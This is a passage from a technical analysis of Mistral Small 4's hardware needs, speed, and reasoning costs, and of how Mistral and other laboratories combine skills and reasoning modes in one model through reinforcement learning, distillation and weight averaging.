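Published hardware requirements vary. Mistral AI's announcement gives the minimum as four "HGX H100", two "HGX H200" or one "DGX B200". These names refer to whole systems with several GPUs each, and four such systems would be far more than a 119 GB model needs, so Mistral probably meant individual GPUs. The SGLang project lists two H100s or one B200 as sufficient. The vLLM project suggests two H200s or two B200s, and advises users who still run out of memory on two H200s to shorten the context window. The lower figures are enough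 to start the model, and the higher ones leave room for many users or long documents.

The download is 242 GB according to Willison, twice what the 8-bit weights need. This is probably because Mistral included the same weights in two file formats, so a user with limited disk space may not need all of it.

### Speed

Mistral claims that Small 4 completes a request in 40% less time than Mistral Small 3 when the server is set up for quick replies, and handles three times as many requests per second when set up for volume. Both claims are plausible. Small 4 does 3.7 times less arithmetic per token than a 24B model, and a server at full capacity could use much of that reduction to handle more requests. A single user gains less because some delays, such as communication between GPUs, do not shrink with the number of active parameters.

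However, Mistral AI does not state which GPUs it used, how long the prompts and answers were, how many requests ran at once, or at what precision it stored either model. The number of GPUs matters most. If Small 4 ran on four and Small 3 on one, three times the requests per second would mean fewer requests per GPU, and a customer would pay more for each request. The claims also cannot apply directly to reasoning mode, because Small 3 had no such mode and a request takes far longer when the model writes pages of reasoning before it answers.

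It is also unclear whether the tests used the small companion model that Mistral released to speed up Small 4. Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B Eagle* explains how to run the two together using a technique called *speculative decoding*. The companion is small enough to guess the next three tokens quickly. Small 4 then checks all three in one pass, keeps those it accepts, and adds one of its own. If every guess is right, the pass produces four tokens instead of one. If the first guess is wrong, the pass produces only one, and the companion's work is wasted. The gain depends on how predictable the text is, so routine code may benefit more than an unusual argument.

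Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and compares their prices, has measured the delay on Mistral's own service. According to its *Mistral Small 4*, the first token of the answer arrives after 1.6 seconds in instruct mode and 14.5 seconds in reasoning mode. A wait of nearly 15 seconds is a good reason to leave reasoning off in a customer-service chat, but it matters much less for a coding agent that will spend several minutes on a bug anyway.

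### What reasoning costs

Mistral charges the same price per token with reasoning on or off ($0.60 per million output tokens), so reasoning costs more only because it produces more tokens. Artificial Analysis counted 23.9 million output tokens when it ran its current set of tests with reasoning on, which would cost about $14 at Mistral's price. The median for comparable models was 63.8 million tokens, which would cost about $38 at the same price. According to Artificial Analysis, Small 4's prices are also below the median for open models of similar size, which is $0.30 per million input tokens and $0.90 per million output tokens.

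This agrees with what Mistral emphasised at launch. On a test of reasoning over long documents, the company reported that Small 4's outputs averaged 1,600 characters, while those of Alibaba's Qwen models averaged 5,800 to 6,100 with comparable scores. On a coding test, Small 4 wrote 20% less than OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. The independent count makes it more credible that Small 4 is brief in general, not just on the tests Mistral selected. However, brevity is only useful if the answer is right, and a model that stops early on a hard problem also uses few tokens.

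How much a customer pays depends mainly on how often they turn reasoning on. Suppose a company sends a million requests a month, and an answer takes 400 tokens in instruct mode and 4,000 in reasoning mode (real lengths vary widely). Excluding input costs, the monthly bill is $240 with reasoning always off and $2,400 with it always on. If the company uses reasoning for a fifth of its requests, it pays $672, of which $480 (71%) is for those requests.

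The company has to select that fifth itself. Small 4's template has no automatic setting, so the model answers even hard questions directly unless the application requests reasoning. Developers no longer need Magistral as a second model, but deciding which requests should use reasoning is nearly the same as deciding which ones to send to Magistral.

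## Mistral's training experiments on whether one skill harms another

A language model uses the same parameters for all its skills, so training that improves its mathematics can make it worse at describing a picture or following an instruction. When the loss is severe, researchers call it *catastrophic forgetting*. Some forgetting was tolerable in Magistral and Devstral because users could choose Mistral Small for ordinary chat, but a merged model has to do the work of all three.

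Mistral has not published tests of Small 4 from before and after each stage of its training. However, its papers on three earlier model families partly address whether training one skill harms another, and the Magistral paper of June 2025 has the most detail.

### How Magistral learned to reason

For Magistral's reinforcement learning, Mistral AI used only problems whose answers a computer could check. It started with about 700,000 mathematics problems and kept 38,000, discarding those that were hard to check and those that were too easy or too hard to learn from. It also collected 35,000 programming problems with tests.

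In each cycle of the training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same problem, and a program gives each answer a reward. An answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's mean reward. Training then makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and those in answers with a negative advantage less likely.

The reward has four parts. The model must put its reasoning between two markers and its result in a fixed form, such as a box for a mathematical answer. An answer that breaks these rules gets 0 and is not checked further, while one that follows them gets 0.1. A correct result adds 0.9. In mathematics, the checking software accepts different ways of writing the same expression. A program must pass every test it is given, up to 20 in total. The model gets another 0.1 if the problem, the reasoning and the answer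 are all in the same language, because without this reward early versions often mixed English, Chinese and Russian. An answer close to the maximum length loses up to 0.1.

Suppose a user asks in French what the web shop's basket costs if the shop applies the 10% voucher twice. The correct total is €81, and the model writes four answers.

| Answer | Format | Correctness | Language | Length | Reward | Advantage |
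|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 81, all in French | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.1 | +0.55 |
| B: 81, reasoning in English | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | +0.45 |
| C: 90, all in French, ends at the length limit | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.45 |
| D: 81, closing marker missing | 0 | not checked | not checked | not checked | 0 | −0.55 |

The mean reward is 2.2 ÷ 4 = 0.55. Answer D has the right total but the lowest advantage, because the checker stops before checking the total. If all four answers had earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing, so Mistral dropped such groups.

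Mistral then rescaled the advantages across each batch of answers by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. If the batch contained only these four answers, the standard deviation would be about 0.50 and the advantages would become 1.09, 0.90, −0.90 and −1.09. Real batches had about 2,000 to 8,000 answers.

GRPO also limits how far one update can go. In training Magistral Medium, a token from a good answer could become 1.26 to 1.28 times as likely as when the model wrote it, and raising its probability further did not improve the training objective. A token with a probability of 10% could therefore rise to about 12.8%.

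None of these rewards protects the model's other skills. Mistral also removed the KL penalty, a common safeguard that limits how far training moves a model from its starting point. In Mistral's experiments, the penalty mostly hindered training. Magistral Medium, which Mistral trained with this method alone, is therefore a fairly demanding test of whether learning to reason causes forgetting. The training changed the model a great deal, raising its score on AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition, from 26.8% to 73.6%.

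### Training on mathematics or code alone

In one experiment, Mistral trained a 24B model on mathematics alone and another on code alone, then tested each on both subjects. The code test was LiveCodeBench, a set of competition-style programming problems.

| Training | AIME 2024 (%) | LiveCodeBench v5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 32.2 | 22.7 |
| Mathematics only | 62.5 | 38.3 |
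| Code only | 49.7 | 42.7 |

Neither mathematics training nor code training harmed the other skill. Training on code alone improved mathematics 58% as much as training on mathematics did, and training on mathematics alone improved code 78% as much as training on code did. Lample likewise told Latent Space that reasoning training on mathematics brings "some transfer" to other areas.

In the same paper, Mistral describes training Mistral Small 24B by reinforcement learning alone, apparently on both mathematics and code. The model scored 65.8% on AIME 2024 and 46.4% on LiveCodeBench, beating the mathematics-only model at mathematics and the code-only model at code. This result is even more encouraging for a merged model, but Mistral does not report whether the three runs were equally long, so the better scores may come from more training.

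Part of the transfer may come from learning to think for longer, which helps with both subjects. Mistral examined how the parameters changed during that last run and found a direction of change that made answers longer. As it moved the model along this direction, the reward rose with the logarithm of the length, so going from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens would help about as much as going from 4,000 to 8,000. This is useful for a reasoning mode but helps little in an instruct mode that is supposed to answer briefly.

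### Images, instructions and tools

The reinforcement learning used only text, although the models Mistral started from could also process images. Mistral thought image understanding might suffer, so it tested the trained models on academic questions that include pictures. It also tested function calling and instruction following. The scores for those two skills are for Magistral Medium, and the image scores probably are too.

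| Ability | Test | Score after training (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | MMMU | 70 | +5 |
| Images | MMMU-Pro, standard | 57.9 | +4.4 |
| Images | MMMU-Pro, vision | 52.1 | +12 |
| Function calling | Mistral's internal test | 87.4 | +0.2 |
| Instruction following | Mistral's version of IFEval | 87.4 | +0.6 |

It makes sense that the model could still understand images after text-only training, which cannot alter the vision encoder because no images pass through it. The language network could still have become worse at using the encoder's output, but apparently it did not.

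The improvement probably comes from better reasoning about the pictures. In one of Mistral's examples, the question is which of four arrows in a picture of water molecules points to a hydrogen bond. Magistral Medium reasons that a hydrogen bond can link two molecules, rules out the three arrows that point within a single molecule, and chooses the fourth. Most of this is chemistry that the model could have learned from text. Mistral found the largest improvements on scientific questions of this kind, so the results do not show that the model became better at, say, reading small print in a screenshot. Mistral also reports no decline on "most" of the image benchmarks, so the score may have fallen on at least one.

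The changes in function calling and instruction following are too small to count as improvements. The public version of IFEval has around 500 prompts, so 0.6 points is about three prompts. The results make a large loss in either skill unlikely. Mistral AI did not report comparable tests of factual knowledge, long documents or ordinary conversation.

Mistral gave Magistral Small an extra stage of training before reinforcement learning, teaching it to imitate Magistral Medium's written-out solutions. To preserve the model's other skills, Mistral made 10% of the examples general instructions. It did not publish a run without them, so we can't tell how much they helped or whether 10% was enough.

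Given the image results, damage from the training is probably not why Mistral AI released the first Magistral Small without image input. The company may not have finished the work needed to offer it.

### Small losses and failed attempts

One of Mistral's experiments did reduce a score. Mistral fine-tuned Mistral Medium 3 on about 1.3 million solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, then trained it with reinforcement learning on its hardest problems. Mistral reports that reinforcement learning added more than 10 points on AIME 2025 and 5 on LiveCodeBench, but the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 72.9% to 71.0%.

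Something similar happened between two releases of Magistral Small. According to Mistral AI's published scores, version 1.1 improved on LiveCodeBench from 55.8% to 59.2% but fell on GPQA Diamond from 68.2% to 65.8%. Version 1.2 reached 70.9% on LiveCodeBench and 70.1% on GPQA Diamond. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so the earlier decline amounts to about four questions and this one to about five. Both may be noise, and the releases differed in too many ways for a controlled comparison. If the declines are real, a merged model could accumulate such losses as its developer adds skills, though version 1.2 suggests that later training can reverse them.

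One of the failed training experiments in the Magistral paper bears on combining skills. To keep a 3B model trying varied solutions, Mistral added a bonus for *entropy*, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Entropy fell despite the bonus when Mistral trained on mathematics alone, but the same bonus made entropy rise far too much when it trained on mathematics and code together. Mistral got better results by adjusting the limit on how much more likely training could make a token. A team that has tuned its training for one skill may therefore have to tune it again when it adds another, even if the skills are compatible.

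Mistral also tried rewarding programs for the share of tests they passed, instead of rewarding only those that passed every test. Training went faster and wasted much less data, but after 250 steps the 24B model scored 2% lower on LiveCodeBench. Mistral suspects that partial rewards encouraged some incorrect solutions.

### What Devstral's training leaves untested

The mathematics and code experiment used competition problems, which are short and self-contained. Agentic coding is different, as Mistral's Devstral paper stresses, so the good results may not carry over to it.

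To train Devstral, the team ran a coding agent on tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of software projects in which an agent can edit and run the code. The agent alternated between reasoning and actions such as opening a file, and unit tests checked its final change. The team fine-tuned Devstral on a large set of these attempts, then on a smaller set that passed stricter filters. The team then trained Devstral further by reinforcement learning on new attempts of its own.

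Devstral's training data also included ordinary text to retain the model's general understanding of language, much as Magistral Small's did. But the only benchmark the paper reports is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues, of which Devstral resolved 46.8% with up to three attempts each. The paper includes no general test from before or after the training, so readers can't tell whether the ordinary text preserved that understanding.

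The effect on image understanding is just as uncertain, because Mistral AI removed the vision encoder before the coding training, and the user who later reattached one published no scores.

For the July 2025 update to Devstral, the team added training with imitations of various agent programs and with two formats for tool calls, so that the model would work better outside OpenHands. They were presumably worried about a narrower kind of harm, in which a model trained in one program picks up habits that only work there. A general model like Small 4 has to work with whatever tools its users have.

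### Ministral 3 still came in two versions

Two months before Small 4, Mistral was still training separate models for direct answers and for reasoning. *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters, each in base, instruct and reasoning versions. The team trained the reasoning version from the base model rather than the instruct version, so the two had separate post-training.

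One experiment suggests why Mistral kept them apart, though the report does not explain the choice directly. The team added varying proportions of long written-out reasoning to the instruct models' training examples. Higher proportions improved the models' results in science and mathematics but also made them second-guess themselves at length. In a sample answer, the model has to find the sum of the number bases above 9 in which 97 is divisible by 17. It repeatedly interrupts itself with "Wait" before it finds bases 21 and 49 and gives the correct answer, 70. The team considered this style "undesirable and unnatural for a general-purpose chat model".

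This is a different problem from forgetting. The model gained a skill and then used it where the user did not want it.

The reasoning versions, by contrast, were worse at general conversation. To address this, Liu and colleagues followed reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and images with a round on general chat and instructions, in which another language model scored each answer against a list of criteria. This improved conversation and instruction following while maintaining, and sometimes raising, scores on science and mathematics.

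They then had the model write pairs of answers and trained it towards the one that a reward model ranked higher. The reward model was given only the final answers, without the reasoning. The 8B and 14B models improved substantially on chat benchmarks. The 3B model did not, although people preferred its answers in Mistral's internal tests. This model had also been the hardest to train for reasoning, producing endless repetition until the team used Magistral Small 1.2 as the 3B model's teacher.

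### From one mode to two

The Magistral and Ministral results make it plausible that Small 4 could gain long reasoning without losing much else, at least when it reasons before answering. Instruct mode is harder to judge. Magistral's instruction-following score held steady, but the Magistral paper does not state whether the model reasoned before answering. If it did, the reasoning could have hidden a decline in its direct answers. Small 4 has to give good direct answers with the same weights it uses for reasoning, and to omit its reasoning when the user has turned it off.

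Ministral's training suggests one way a model could learn to reason at length only when told to. Liu and colleagues gave the reasoning models both short and long solutions to imitate, and put a special system prompt before the long ones. The settings block in Small 4's template could serve the same purpose as that prompt. But the researchers report no test of the reasoning models without the prompt, and Mistral has not confirmed that it trained Small 4 this way.

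Small 4's design adds further uncertainty because it is a mixture of experts, while Magistral, Devstral and Ministral 3 are all dense models. In a mixture of experts, coding and conversation may rely partly on different experts, which could limit how much training for one harms the other. But all tokens share the attention layers and the routers, and a router that changes during coding training may send ordinary conversation to less suitable experts.

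Size may matter too, since the smallest Ministral had the most trouble. Small 4 is hard to place by size because it stores far more parameters than any Ministral but uses fewer per token than the 8B model.

Mistral has not published a direct test of whether training one skill harms another, for Small 4 or for any of the earlier models. Such a test would train separate copies of one base model for conversation, reasoning and agentic coding, plus one copy for all three. Each skill would need the same amount of training in every copy that learns it, and the combined copy would need testing with reasoning on and off.

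## Other laboratories' experiments with combining skills and reasoning modes

Mistral has not published its training method for Small 4, but other laboratories have described how they combined skills and reasoning modes, and what performance they lost by doing so. Some trained one model on all the skills and modes at once. Others trained several specialist models, then either had a single model learn from them or averaged their parameters.

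### Training on everything at once

In joint post-training, the developer trains one model on a mixture of examples and tasks for all the skills. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on a Chinese open-weight model, says that DeepSeek trained the model on reasoning, agent work and human preferences in a single stage of reinforcement learning because training in successive stages often causes catastrophic forgetting.

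Alibaba's Qwen team measured what pooling gained and lost. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the team first trained Qwen3-32B, a dense model, to reason about mathematics, code, logic and science. It then broadened the model in two pooled stages. In the first, the model imitated examples from many areas, including translation, creative writing and role-play, some with written-out reasoning and some without. In the second, it practised more than 20 kinds of task by reinforcement learning. Fixed rules scored some of the answers, and other language models scored the rest. These are the model's scores in reasoning mode:

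| Test | After reasoning training | After pooled examples | After pooled reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| ToolUse (Qwen's internal test) | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended requests) | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 |

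The model became much better at following instructions and using tools, but lost 2.4 points in mathematics and 2.7 in programming. The team suspects that the wider range of tasks weakened the model's ability to solve the hardest problems, and says it accepted this for versatility. The losses are small but probably real, since both scores fell in both stages and the team averaged its results over 64 attempts at each AIME question.

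Magistral's training showed no such conflict between mathematics and code. But those two skills are much more similar to each other than to role-play, and a merged model has to cover the whole range.

### Learning from several specialists

A laboratory can also train a separate model for each skill before combining the skills in one model. For DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train copies of one base model separately in mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general agent tasks, agentic coding, agentic search, writing and question answering. It then used these specialists to generate training examples for a single model, the *student*. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes the student as only marginally worse than the specialists and says that the pooled reinforcement learning then removed the remaining gap.

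A student model that only imitates finished solutions gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. *On-policy distillation* addresses this by having the student write the answer itself while a specialist model grades every token. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes how the Chinese company Xiaomi used this method to train a mixture-of-experts model with 309 billion parameters, 15 billion of them active.

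Suppose the student is explaining how to fix the web shop's bug, and its next word will be either "add" or "delete". The student gives "add" a probability of 0.8 and "delete" 0.2, while the coding specialist gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The grade is the natural logarithm of the specialist's probability divided by the student's. If the student writes "delete", the grade is ln(0.6 ÷ 0.2) = +1.10, and training makes that word more likely. If it writes "add", the grade is ln(0.4 ÷ 0.8) = −0.69, and training makes it less likely. In Magistral's training, every token in an answer shared one advantage, so training also discouraged the good steps in a failed solution. Xiaomi added ordinary rewards for correct results to these grades, so the student can surpass its teachers.

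Xiaomi compared the student with the best available teacher on 12 benchmarks. On five of them the best teacher was the student's own earlier version, so only seven test whether the student matched a separate specialist. Five of those seven are:

| Test | Student before (%) | Best specialist (%) | Student after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
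| τ²-bench (using tools) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (agentic coding) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (searching the web) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |

The student slightly surpassed the specialists in mathematics, programming and tool use. In agentic coding it scored 0.8 points lower, a difference of four of the benchmark's 500 issues, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to replace a model like Devstral. But the student gained only about a third of the specialist's advantage in web search, and its creative writing score fell from 90.1 to 86.2. Xiaomi's claim that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance in every domain is therefore too strong.

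DeepSeek adopted on-policy distillation for its next model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that it entirely replaced the pooled reinforcement learning of V3.2, with more than ten specialists as teachers. DeepSeek also changed the grading. Instead of grading only the word the student happened to write, it compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens. In the example above, this gives

0.8 × ln(0.8 ÷ 0.4) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.6) = 0.33.

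This quantity, the KL divergence, is zero when student and specialist agree exactly. DeepSeek minimises the sum of the divergences from all the specialists, each weighted by importance. The calculation is demanding with a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, but its result is steadier than a grade that could be +1.10 or −0.69 depending on one random choice.

DeepSeek says this largely avoids the losses often seen with weight averaging and pooled reinforcement learning. Its judgement deserves some weight because the company used pooled reinforcement learning in the previous version.

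Distillation can also take little compute. The Qwen team compared two ways of improving the same 8B model. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU hours and raised its AIME 2024 score from 55.0% to 67.6%, while on-policy distillation from a larger Qwen3 model took 1,800 GPU hours and raised it to 74.4%. These figures exclude the compute used to train the teacher, but a company with finished specialist models has already done that training. The teachers also don't need the same architecture as the student, so Magistral and Devstral could in principle have taught Small 4 if all three models divided text into the same tokens.

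By 2026, merging specialist models was common. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2 as further examples, and *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) describes a similar process for Qwen3.5-Omni. Xiaomi's later MiMo-V2.5 is perhaps the closest match to Small 4's range of skills. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) calls it the first publicly reported case of the approach in a natively multimodal model. Its teachers strengthened perception, reasoning and agent work in one network. They could include a frozen copy of the student, which kept the student from drifting on prompts where the other teachers would have pushed it toward unfamiliar behavior.

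According to the survey, the developer still has to decide which teacher is relevant to a prompt and what to do when teachers conflict. A request about the web shop's bug could require teachers of image understanding, reasoning and coding at once.

A student model that learns two skills from two teachers also may not be able to use them together. DeepSeek had examples of long reasoning without tools and of tool use without long reasoning. For V3.2, it wrote a system prompt that told the model to call tools during its reasoning. The model succeeded only occasionally, but often enough for reinforcement learning to build on. Mistral would have faced much the same problem if it wanted the model to use Magistral's long reasoning while reading files, editing and testing as Devstral does.

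### Averaging the parameters

Weight averaging combines several models with the same architecture and size by taking a weighted mean of each parameter, with no further training. Whether the result works depends on how the models are related.

Averaging the parameters of two perfect models can produce a useless one. For example, a network might have only two parameters, a and b, and multiply its input by a and then by b. If the correct output is four times the input, a model with a = 2 and b = 2 is right, and so is one with a = −2 and b = −2, because the two minus signs cancel. Their average has a = 0 and b = 0, so it outputs zero whatever the input.

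Averaging the first model with another correct one, with a = 1.6 and b = 2.5, gives a model with a = 1.8 and b = 2.25. This model multiplies its input by 4.05, an error of about 1%. Averaging works here because the two models solve the problem in nearly the same way. Specialists trained briefly from a shared starting point are more likely to be this similar than models trained independently.

Averaging specialist models dilutes what each one learned, even when they are compatible. If coding training raises a parameter from 1 to 2 while five other specialists leave it at 1, an equal average of the six gives 1.17, so the merged model keeps only about a sixth of the coding model's change to that parameter.

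*Command A* (2025) describes how the Canadian company Cohere built a 111B model by merging specialist models. Cohere first trained a general instruct model, then used it to make six specialists, for code, safety, retrieval from documents, mathematics, multilingual work and long contexts, and averaged them. It trained six new specialists from that average using reinforcement learning and preference data, and averaged those too. Finally, it trained the result on human preferences, partly to repair faults that the merging had introduced.

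Cohere chose the weights by trial and error, guided by about 500 evaluation metrics. More complicated merging formulas did not significantly improve the results. Giving a specialist more weight usually improved its own skill, but the damage to the other skills was much harder to predict. Some specialists also "collided", meaning that including one in the average weakened the others' skills. Small differences in how the specialists formatted their answers could cause this. Cohere therefore gave each specialist a little training data from the other areas, and concluded that keeping the specialists consistent mattered more than making each one as good as possible.

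According to Cohere, the merged model, Command A, stayed within a few percentage points of the reasoning specialists on most benchmarks. However, it scored 23.3% on AIME 2024, less than Magistral Medium's starting model scored before reasoning training. Its results are therefore weak evidence about averaging a model that reasons for thousands of tokens with one that answers briefly.

*Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) reports uneven results from merging five specialists built on the 8B model Llama 3.1, using a method similar to averaging. The best mathematics specialist scored 46.8% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and the best code specialist scored 54.3% on HumanEval+. A merge of the two kept most of both skills, scoring 40.6% and 49.4%. But when the mathematics specialist was merged with the one that was best at following instructions, the IFEval score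 dropped from 54.5% to 26.8%, below the 32.4% average of the two specialists' scores. A merge of Magistral's and Mistral Small's abilities would have to avoid this kind of loss.

None of this proves which method Mistral used, and Lample's account of how Mistral merges capabilities fits all three. Mistral could not have built Small 4 by averaging the 24B specialists it had released, but it could have trained new specialists from Small 4's own base model and averaged those. Distillation is a reasonable guess because many laboratories have adopted it and Magistral Small had already learned from Magistral Medium's solutions.

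### Teaching one model two modes

Reasoning mode and instruct mode are harder to combine than mathematics and code, because the model has to give a long or short answer to the same question depending on a few tokens in the prompt.

The Qwen team taught Qwen3 to both reason at length and answer directly in the first of its two pooled stages, which it calls Thinking Mode Fusion. To preserve the model's existing ability to reason at length, the team had it write the reasoning examples and kept only suitable ones. The direct answers came from a separate, carefully selected collection. A short flag in the user's message or the system prompt indicated which kind of answer to give. Some reasoning examples had no flag, so Qwen3 learned to reason by default, whereas Small 4 answers directly by default. The team also inserted several flags into longer conversations, and the model learned to obey the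 latest one.

In the direct examples, the answer begins with an empty reasoning block. A developer can insert the same empty block at the start of the model's answer, which ends the reasoning before the model writes anything. Small 4 has to follow its reasoning setting without a pre-inserted block.

After fusion, Qwen3-32B followed the flags in 88.7% of cases on an internal test with changing flags. The pooled reinforcement learning, which included rewards for following them, raised this to 98.9%. That is good enough for a chat assistant, but the remaining 1.1% might still matter for a service with a million requests a day.

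Long reasoning helped the final model much more in mathematics and coding than in instruction following or tool use. Qwen3-32B scored 81.4% on AIME 2024 in reasoning mode and 31.0% in instruct mode. On LiveCodeBench it scored 65.7% and 31.3%. The two modes were within two points of each other on IFEval, and instruct mode did slightly better on the internal tool-use test. Of the 2.4-point fall in mathematics in the table above, 1.9 points came in the fusion stage. The examples in that stage differed in subject as well as in mode, so combining the modes may not explain the whole fall.

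A useful side effect of fusion was that the model could answer from incomplete reasoning, although the Qwen team had not trained it to do this. When the reasoning reaches a limit set by the user, the software can interrupt it and insert a sentence saying that time is short, and the model then answers. Small 4 has no documented equivalent.

DeepSeek instead treats the modes much like additional skills. For V3.2, it used different models to generate the long reasoning and the direct answers. For V4, it trained separate specialists for different amounts of reasoning, using different length penalties, and distilled them into one model with three modes. In the most thorough mode, the system prompt also begins with an instruction to the model to check its logic against every alternative and edge case.

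In July 2025, two months after the Qwen3 report, the Qwen team went back from hybrid models to training instruct and reasoning models separately. It said it had listened to users and wanted the best possible quality from each kind of model. The newer Qwen3.5 family seems to offer both modes in one model again, since *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tests several Qwen3.5 models with reasoning on and off. Reasoning raised the accuracy of the 27B model from 53.4% to 67.0% but lowered that of the 4B model from 58.6% to 54.0%. Users of a small model may therefore get better results with reasoning off, even on a task that appears to require it.

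### Reasoning that leaks into instruct mode

A hybrid model can still reason in its visible answer when reasoning mode is off, which Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) call leakage in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*. They gave Qwen3-8B a geometry problem about a triangle inscribed in a circle. In instruct mode, the model left the reasoning block empty, as it should, but worked through the problem in the visible answer, wrote "Wait" partway through, and arrived at 51, which was incorrect. In reasoning mode, it found the correct answer, 113. Mistral had seen the same behavior when it added long reasoning examples to the training of its Ministral instruct models.

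To measure leakage under controlled conditions, Wang and colleagues trained three copies of a 7B base model on 80,000 examples each. One copy was trained only on long reasoning, one only on direct answers, and the third, a hybrid, on a mix of both in a ratio of about five to four.

| Training | Mode tested | MATH-500 (%) | Mean tokens | AIME 2024 (%) | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | reasoning | 86.7 | 4,341 | 33.3 | 12,325 |
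| Hybrid | reasoning | 86.1 | 4,539 | 29.3 | 12,615 |
| Direct answers only | instruct | 53.1 | 430 | 2.3 | 583 |
| Hybrid | instruct | 77.4 | 2,971 | 5.0 | 854 |

The hybrid performed only slightly worse in reasoning mode, though the four-point difference on AIME may be more than chance. In instruct mode, its answers to MATH-500 were seven times as long as those of the model trained only on direct answers, and far more accurate. This leakage of reasoning into instruct mode is bad for a user who wants a quick, cheap reply, but it often improves the answer.

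The team then varied the training, and four changes made the instruct answers shorter:

- **More data.** With 140,000 examples instead of 20,000, the average answer to MATH-500 fell to 776 tokens, close to the 609 of an ordinary instruct model.
- **Different questions for each mode.** This worked slightly better than giving the model a long and a short answer to the same question.
- **A larger share of direct answers.** A moderate increase shortened the answers in instruct mode and left reasoning mode largely unaffected.
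- **Reasoning first, then both modes.** With 20,000 examples, this order gave answers of 870 tokens on MATH-500, against 2,214 when the team mixed everything from the start.

The Qwen team also used the last of these orders. Wang and colleagues suggest that long reasoning examples dominate mixed training, so teaching a model to reason first lets later training focus on when to reason. They have not tested this explanation separately.

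Their final recipe used 140,000 examples and trained reasoning first. Compared with their ordinary mixed training, it cut the average instruct answer on MATH-500 from 1,086 tokens to 586, and the number of words such as "wait" from 5,917 to 522, with no loss of accuracy. On MMLU-STEM, a test of scientific and technical knowledge, it halved the length of the answers, but accuracy fell from 81.0% to 60.6%, below the 66.3% of an ordinary instruct model. These results do not support the paper's claim of better control with no downside. The earlier hybrid apparently did well on this test because it was reasoning when it was not supposed to.

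Much of the same team later tried changing the network itself. *Path-Lock Expert* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives each layer two versions of its feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. One version runs in reasoning mode and the other in instruct mode, and the flag in the prompt determines which is used for the whole answer. Both modes share the attention layers. The network does no more computation per token than an ordinary one and needs about a third fewer parameters than two complete models.

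They compared it with an ordinary 4B network trained on the same data. On AIME 2024 in instruct mode, the divided network's answers averaged 4,101 tokens, compared with 8,665 for the ordinary network, and its accuracy was higher, at 44.7% compared with 35.3%. In reasoning mode, both networks' accuracy was about 60%. On GPQA Diamond, the divided network's instruct answers averaged 736 tokens, compared with 2,514, with practically the same accuracy. The benefit was less consistent with an older 7B model, whose answers on GPQA Diamond became longer.

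These results suggest that some leakage comes from using the same parameters for both modes. Small 4 does not reserve experts for either mode, but it would get some of the same separation if its routers learned to favour different experts in each.

### One model or two

The most striking result in favour of separate models comes from tests of the Qwen team's releases by Wang and colleagues. The hybrid Qwen3-4B scored 23.3% on AIME 2024 in instruct mode, while the separate Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 63.3%. This would be a very strong argument against hybrids if separation alone caused the difference.

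But the two models had different post-training, and the researchers warn against comparing their accuracy directly. The separate model also reasons at length despite its name, averaging 9,932 tokens per answer on AIME. On GPQA Diamond, where it averaged only 445 tokens, it lost its advantage, scoring 42.3% while the hybrid averaged 2,679 tokens and scored 47.0%. Longer answers may explain much of the apparent advantage of separate models.

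For a single model, the best evidence from a finished product is the comparison between Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B, the Qwen team's earlier dedicated reasoning model of the same size. In reasoning mode, the hybrid Qwen3-32B did better on 17 of 23 benchmarks, including AIME 2024 (81.4% against 79.5%) and LiveCodeBench (65.7% against 62.7%), even though its scores on those two had fallen during the pooled stages. The hybrid had a newer base model, so this comparison again doesn't isolate the effect of merging. It does show that improvements between generations can outweigh the losses from merging, which is enough for a customer replacing an older specialist model.

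The controlled experiments had less dramatic results. Reasoning mode lost between half a point and four points. The larger problem was in instruct mode, where a hybrid tends either to write too much or to lose accuracy when trained to be brief. If merging weakened Small 4, the effect is most likely to appear in instruct mode, on questions that Mistral Small 3.2 answered briefly and correctly.

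## Benchmark results against the specialised models and against competitors

Mistral published five charts of Small 4's results, all of which appear in NVIDIA's copy of the model card. Two compare Small 4 with Mistral's own models. The other three compare it with other companies' models, on one test each of mathematics, programming and reasoning over long documents. The charts are images, and Mistral's text gives only one of the scores, so most of the figures quoted elsewhere are other people's readings of the charts. Independent testers, mainly Artificial Analysis, have tested more of the skills that Small 4 combines.

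### Mistral's own figures

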